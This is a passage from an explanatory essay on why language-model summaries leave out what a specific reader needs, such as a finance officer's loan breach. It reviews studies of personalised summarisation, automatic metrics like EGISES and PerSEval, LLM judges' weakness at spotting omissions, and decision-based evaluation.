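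Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 245 news stories, each with ten articles. GPT-4o judged which questions about the articles each summary answered correctly, and coverage was the share it did. They also had GPT-4o invent users with different interests and measured coverage of the questions relevant to each user. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | All questions: single prompt | All questions: model selects points | All questions: rule selects points | Relevant questions: single prompt | Relevant questions: rule with relevance |
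|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.2 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 40.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.8 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.3 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 45.0 |

The rule scored highest with every model, but its lead over having a model select the points was less than one point with GPT-4o, the strongest model on a single prompt. The rule also spread coverage more evenly over the ten articles. With a single prompt, GPT-4o's summaries had covered the first articles most, and Llama's the last.

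With three of the four models, most of the improvement on relevant questions came from choosing varied points without considering the user's interests. Adding relevance raised coverage by only 2 to 4 points. The summaries were hundreds of words long, so a varied selection could serve several kinds of user at once. A list of three insights has much less room. In the six-finding report, the most varied choice might be the loan breach, the pump test and the contract clause, which is less useful to every reader than the bland summary. Rewarding variety can prevent repetition, but choosing the right points still requires knowing who will read the summary.

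### Separating length from selection

The failure also occurs with short sources. In the study by Trienes and colleagues, summaries of clinical trial abstracts tended to omit statistics that physicians considered essential. If a model could recall everything in a 200-page report and still left out the loan breach, the report's length might have made the failure worse by adding more findings to choose from, but it wouldn't be the basic cause.

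To separate the two, researchers could write one paragraph about the loan breach and put it near the start, middle or end of reports of 10, 50 and 200 pages. They would ask a model for the top three insights many times, sometimes mentioning that the reader is a finance officer who has to check the company's loans. In separate conversations, they would ask directly whether the company had breached a loan condition. The reader and her need would stay the same throughout.

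Length wouldn't explain the omission if the model always answered the direct question about the breach correctly but left the breach out of its summaries equally often at every length. If its answers got worse as the report grew, it would be failing to retrieve the breach at all. If its answers stayed correct but it omitted the breach more often from summaries of longer reports, the extra findings might be taking the breach's place. Researchers could check this by comparing reports padded with trivial material to reports padded with findings that matter to other readers. If only the second kind made omissions more common, the model would probably be leaving out the breach to make room for other findings.

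Answering the direct question is easier than summarising, because the question specifies what to look for. A correct answer would show that the model could find the breach, but not that it had considered the breach when choosing its three insights.

No published experiment of exactly this kind has turned up, although some come close. *MUDDLE* (2026) kept a source document fixed while adding other documents around it, and found only small differences in accuracy. But it ran each condition only once, and accuracy doesn't measure whether a summary contained what a particular reader wanted.

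Laban and colleagues also shortened the source while keeping the query fixed. Nine models summarized both the full 93,000-token collection and a 15,000-token version containing only the documents with the most relevant insights. Their average coverage was 62% with the full collection and 70% with the short version, so cutting the source to about a sixth of its length removed only about a fifth of the shortfall. Two people who wrote summaries from the short version averaged 74.5%, which suggests that part of the remaining shortfall came from the difficulty of the task or the strictness of the scoring.

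These results fit the view that length makes the failure worse without being its main cause, but the models date from 2024 and the query specified which subtopic the reader wanted. A finance officer who asks only for the top three insights tells a model much less about what she wants, and we don't know how much more the source's length would matter in her case.

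## Whether anyone can tell that a summary missed its reader

The finance officer can check whether a summary's statements are true, but she can't find out what it left out without reading the report herself. If each of the three insights comes with a page number, she can verify them by reading three pages. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, that takes about five minutes, however long the report is. Looking for omissions takes about 17 minutes if the report has 10 pages and five and a half hours if it has 200. She could read a sample, but 20 pages chosen at random from the 200 would have only a one in ten chance of including the page about the loan breach. Searching for "loan" would be quicker, but only if she already suspected a problem.

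Satisfaction ratings can fail to show that a summary left out what its reader cared about. Suppose two companies publish similar reports, but only one company has breached a loan condition, and a model gives both finance officers the same summary about growth, timeline and staffing. That may be the best possible summary for the officer whose company is in good standing. The other officer reads the same words, so she has no reason to rate them lower unless she knows more about her company's loans. She may find out about the breach when the bank calls, probably long after she has rated the summary.

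People who know the material can more easily notice when a summary leaves something out. The physicians in Kahl and colleagues' hospital trial often noticed missing information, but they could open the patient's chart, whereas the finance officer asked for a summary so that she wouldn't have to read the report.

### Five tests of automatic measures

Developers also score summaries automatically. Some measures count the words a summary shares with a reference text, and others use a language model as a judge. Cachola and colleagues, whose 20 volunteers compared personalised and generic summaries, also tested whether such measures respond to changes that would matter to a reader. They took 50 documents from each of four collections of scientific texts and changed the summaries in five ways. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Prometheus 7B served as judges.

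| Change to the summary | What the score should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to five sentences from other documents | Fall | Most shared-word scores fell, but only two of Llama's ten scores passed |
| Rebuild the summary one sentence at a time | Rise | Most shared-word scores fell, most of Llama's rose, and none of Prometheus's passed |
| Lengthen it without adding information | Stay the same | Almost every score changed |
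| Shorten it without losing information | Stay the same | Almost every score changed |
| Rewrite it for an undergraduate, a journalist or an expert | Fall | One of Llama's scores passed, and four of Prometheus's rose sharply |

No measure passed every test it should have. The last test is the closest to our problem because it changes the intended reader. Prometheus's scores for fluency, informativeness, overall quality and factual support all rose when the summary was rewritten for someone else.

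That test is weaker than the others, though. A measure passed if its average score had a rank correlation of at least 0.4, in the right direction, with the level of change. The correlation seems to rest on only four versions, the original and three rewrites. Four scores in random order would pass 38% of the time, and 17% of the time they would show a correlation of 0.8 or more in the wrong direction. The order of the levels is also questionable, because a journalist isn't obviously further from the original reader than an undergraduate. And a judge without information about the reader has no reason to mark down a good summary written for journalists.

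### Agreement with readers' choices

Cachola and colleagues also checked whether the measures gave higher scores to the summaries the volunteers preferred. The table gives the agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Kind of measure | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional measures | -0.03 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Prometheus as judge | -0.15 | 0.16 | -0.02 |
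| Llama as judge | -0.18 | 0.05 | -0.09 |

If every comparison had a winner and each side won half the time, an alpha of 0.17 would mean picking the reader's favourite about 59% of the time. Readers' inconsistency can't explain such a low figure. If each choice matched a lasting preference 80% of the time, people would repeat 68% of their choices, which is the rate found in the chatbot-memory experiment. A perfect measure would then reach an alpha of about 0.6.

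The traditional measures compared each summary with just the titles of the ten papers it covered. A good answer to a nurse's question need not share many words with those titles, so the results for these measures are less surprising than they look.

The measures also failed to detect that readers clearly preferred DeepSeek's summaries to Llama's. A rule that always picked DeepSeek's would have predicted readers' choices between the two models fairly well, without any information about the reader. The low agreement is therefore partly a failure to detect a difference in general quality, and not only a result of readers' personal needs.

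### Why the reader's profile didn't help

Two of the measures used the volunteer's profile. Persona Precision is the share of a summary's facts that a model considers relevant to the reader. For Persona Recall, the model lists what the reader would need from the source, then checks how much of the list the summary covers. The two measures' alphas ranged from -0.15 to -0.09, slightly worse than chance.

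Cachola and colleagues conclude that the problem is how these measures define satisfaction, not a lack of information about the reader. Both measures assume that the model's idea of what a reader needs matches the reader's own, and both count every need equally. Suppose the model's list for the finance officer contains growth, timeline, staffing and the loan breach. The bland summary covers the first three, and another summary covers the breach instead of staffing, so both score 75%. If we weight the items by her scores, the bland summary gets 16 of 26 points (62%) and the other gets 21 (81%).

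A better measure would also have to account for what the reader already knows. The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment didn't test a weighted measure, and someone would still have to find the weights. The experiment also used only 20 readers and two fairly old judge models, so it can't show that a current frontier model would do as badly.

### Do summaries differ as much as their readers?

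EGISES, a metric Vansh and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures whether a model's summaries for different readers differ as much as the summaries those readers wanted. If two readers want very different summaries and get the same one, the model hasn't adapted to them.

For one reader, the calculation averages this ratio over the other readers:

responsiveness = min(X, Y) / max(X, Y)

X is the distance between the summaries that two readers wanted, and Y is the distance between the summaries they got. The weights on both distances depend on how far each summary is from the source, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. Averaging over readers and documents gives the model's responsiveness. EGISES is 1 minus that figure, so a lower score is better.

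In *PerSEval*, Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can score well on EGISES with summaries that nobody wants. In their example, Alice follows civilian distress in a war and Bob follows the fighting. If a model gives one of them a summary about the Israeli prime minister and the other a summary about protests, it has responded to the difference between them, but neither summary covers what its reader follows. They also proved that accuracy can change while responsiveness stays the same.

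Their own measure, PerSEval, multiplies responsiveness by a factor that falls when summaries are inaccurate:

PerSEval = responsiveness × (1 − P)

P = 1 / (1 + 10³ × e^(−50 × (drop + inconsistency)))

drop = 1 / (1 + 10⁴ × e^(−10 × b / (1 − b)))

inconsistency = 1 / (1 + 10⁴ × e^(−10 × (d − b) / (m − b)))

Here d is the distance between what this reader wanted and what they got, m is its average over all readers of the document, and b is its smallest value. The drop is large if even the closest match was poor, and the inconsistency is large if this reader's match was much worse than the closest one. The constants are those Dasgupta and colleagues used, rounded slightly. Good accuracy never raises the score above the model's responsiveness, because otherwise an accurate summary that ignored its readers could pass as personalised.

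### Two readers and four pairs of summaries

Suppose the finance officer wants growth, timeline and the loan breach (A, B and D), and the engineer wants growth, timeline and the failed pump test (A, B and E). Let the distance between two summaries be the fraction of each summary's three findings that the other lacks. The summaries the two readers want are then a third apart. If we leave out each reader's comparison with herself, the weights for two readers are 1.

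| Officer gets | Engineer gets | Responsiveness | PerSEval | Total value to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| A, B, D | A, B, E | 1 | 1.00 | 43 |
| A, B, E | A, B, D | 1 | 1.00 | 25 |
| A, B, D | A, B, C | 1 | 0.50 | 38 |

Responsiveness correctly separates the first two rows. In the third row, the model has sent each reader the other's summary, and both would have been better off with the bland one, but responsiveness is still perfect.

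PerSEval hardly penalises the swap either. Two of the three findings in each summary match what its reader wanted, so the drop is small, and both readers are served equally badly, so there is almost no inconsistency. In the last row, the officer gets exactly what she wants and the engineer gets the bland summary. The total is 13 points higher than for the swap, but PerSEval halves that score because the engineer was served worse than the officer.

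This example is harsher than many real cases. If the swapped summaries had contained only one of the three findings each reader wanted, PerSEval would have been close to zero, as it would be for the summaries Dasgupta and colleagues describe. But this example shows that the distance gives all findings the same weight, as Persona Recall does. Losing the loan breach counts the same as losing the timeline, although the breach matters twice as much to the officer.

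The human evidence for PerSEval is also indirect. Dasgupta and colleagues used news headlines that readers had written to suit themselves, about four per article. They asked 169 students how similar pairs of headlines were and built a human version of the score from the answers. Across ten models, it had a rank correlation of 0.62 with PerSEval. However, the students weren't judging whether a headline suited them, and the human version took its accuracy penalty from automatic measures. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* later used PerSEval to compare personalised summarisers.

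### When more information makes the score worse

Patel, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?*, used EGISES to test whether models benefit from information about a reader. Their test, iCOPERNICUS, adds three kinds of information: headlines the reader has written, a history of the articles they read or skipped, and the same details for a second reader with different tastes. A model that can use this information should become more responsive with each addition.

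Of the 17 small models tested, all from 2023 or early 2024, 15 did worse with richer prompts. For example, Llama 2 13B's EGISES score improved from 0.412 to 0.357 when the model received two sample headlines as well as the reader's history, but worsened to 0.474 when it also received a second reader's details.

But the extra information left less room for the article. Patel and colleagues kept every prompt at about 3,700 tokens, so the model received up to 2,500 tokens of the article when it had only the reader's history, 1,300 when it also had sample headlines, and 1,100 when it had both for two readers. A model given less of the article may write less suitable headlines, however well it uses the information about the reader. EGISES also ignores accuracy, so some of the improved scores may not reflect better headlines.

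### Questions that the reader can't answer

An evaluator could instead take the reader's place and look for what she can't understand. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for agents' replies in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*. Agents are models that carry out a long task with tools and then report back, and the person who requested the work usually sees only the final reply. In one case, the agent cited "R07", the label under which it had found a paper, without explaining the label.

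Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash play the requester, with access to the request, the requester's files and earlier replies, but not to the agent's work. It listed the questions a requester would need answered to understand the reply. It then searched the reply and the earlier material for each answer and had to quote the passage that gave it. A question without an answer counted as a gap. The reply also failed if it was in the wrong language or didn't answer the request.

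Five people judged 300 replies from the same position:

| Gaps the model found | Replies | Failed by most of the five people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 26% |
| One | 75 | 71% |
| Two or more | 117 | 94% |

The model's overall verdicts agreed with the majority about as well as an individual person's did. This is much better than the near-chance agreement that Cachola and colleagues found, but Jiang and colleagues tested something easier. Each question has to concern particular words in the reply, and the prompt rules out requests for more detail. The questions can therefore reveal an unexplained "R07" but not a loan breach that the summary never mentions. The simulated requester would probably pass the bland summary, since the finance officer would understand all of it.

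To find omissions, Jiang and colleagues needed a separate checker with access to the agent's work record. It listed key results that the user needed but the reply didn't mention, and found an average of 0.68 per reply. When they told the agents what to include, such as the result, the next step and a definition of every unfamiliar name, the average fell to 0.54. Both figures depend on the checker's own judgment of what the user needed.

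### From missing facts to misplaced emphasis

Language models are poor at noticing that something is missing, even when they have the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had one note that matched the facts drawn from a consultation and a copy of it with one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

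Fox and colleagues tested whether eight kinds of model judge scored the flawed copy lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges got 0.79 to 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it had been omitted. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't make the judges usable. Fox and colleagues suspect that "is anything missing?" is a poor question because a gap gives the model nothing to check. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models also did badly at finding omitted text, and did worse when there were fewer omissions. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped substantially, but that requires already knowing where the gaps are.

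Listing the facts in the source first, then checking the note for each one, worked better. One version caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single request, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions. This may be due more to the model judges than to omissions being hard to catch, because Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as other errors.

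A complete list of facts is useful for checking a clinical note, which is supposed to record nearly everything important. It is much less useful for checking a summary that picks three insights from a report of 500 findings, because any such summary omits 497 of them. A perfect detector of missing facts would flag the summary the finance officer likes best as readily as the bland one. Detecting the wrong emphasis requires knowing that the loan breach matters more to her than the staffing figures.

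Even in medicine, it is hard for models to judge which details matter. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same details, the models' agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other models reached 0.66 with written criteria. Physicians can largely agree on such criteria because they share an interest in the patient's safety, but someone would have to write different criteria for finance officers, engineers and lawyers.

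A summary can also misplace emphasis when it leaves nothing out. A long summary might mention the loan breach in its ninth paragraph, where she never sees it. Similarly, neither of the better methods reliably detected that a fact was missing from its proper place in a note if it was restated under another heading. A reader who relies on the examination section could still miss that fact.

### Comparing decisions

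Emphasis matters less if we test what the reader does with the summary. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, judge a summary by whether it leads to the same decisions as the source. Their example is an adviser who briefs a politician. The briefing succeeds if the politician decides as they would have done after reading all the documents. The error rate is

error = P(decision from the summary ≠ decision from the source)

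Spärck Jones's test for librarians used the same idea. A similar test can reveal an omission that the finance officer would never notice. Researchers could give some finance officers the summary and others the full report, then ask both groups whether the company needs to contact its bank. If those who read the full report said yes far more often, the summary would have failed, even if all its readers were satisfied.

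This works only if we know which decision to test, and Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that the person or model writing a summary usually doesn't. They therefore estimate how much information a summariser's output shares with its sources:

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the source text T, and H(T | S) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the summary S. The difference between them is the information the summary shares with the source. This shared information provably sets upper and lower limits on the error for any decision. When a summariser preserves more of it, both limits fall or stay the same.

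But those limits can be too wide to help a particular reader. Suppose each of the six findings is a yes-or-no fact, equally likely to go either way and unrelated to the others. Any summary that reports three of them then shares exactly three bits of information with the report. With a summary of A, B and C, the officer has to guess whether there has been a breach and is wrong half the time, but with a summary of A, B and D she is never wrong. The amount of shared information can't distinguish the two summaries unless the measure also takes her task into account.

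Testing real decisions also takes a lot of work. Someone has to establish what the full source implies, and the readers mustn't know the answer beforehand. The writer of the summary mustn't know the test either, which was the problem with Chan and colleagues' comprehension questions. Still, testing decisions is the only approach here that would catch the missing breach without relying on the reader to notice it or on a model's estimate of how much it matters.

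### Training without a signal

Training can directly correct a mistake only if the feedback changes when the model makes it. If the finance officer gives the bland summary the same rating whether or not the report contains a breach, that rating won't train the model to mention the breach. Collecting more such ratings wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would using a model judge that misses the same omission.

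One advantage of the comparisons used to fit reward models is that a person who sees two summaries can learn from one what the other left out, but only if one of them mentions the breach. If a model includes it in only 2% of its summaries, exactly one of two independent drafts will mention it about 4% of the time. In nearly all the other pairs, both drafts omit it, and the person chooses between them for some other reason. With 16 drafts, the chance that at least one mentions the breach rises to 28%. The person must then recognise that it matters, and a hired labeller may not.

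This was less of a problem for Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers could read each Reddit post in full. Few labellers will read 200 pages before each choice. Developers could have them compare summaries of short documents instead. What the model learns might carry over to long ones, but developers would still need to test the long summaries with a method that detects omissions.

Users also leave some evidence after the rating. If the finance officer comes back a week later and asks, "Does the report say anything about our loans?", her question suggests that the summary missed something. With her permission, a developer could connect the question to the earlier summary and learn from it, but this wouldn't reveal cases where readers never found out that something was missing.
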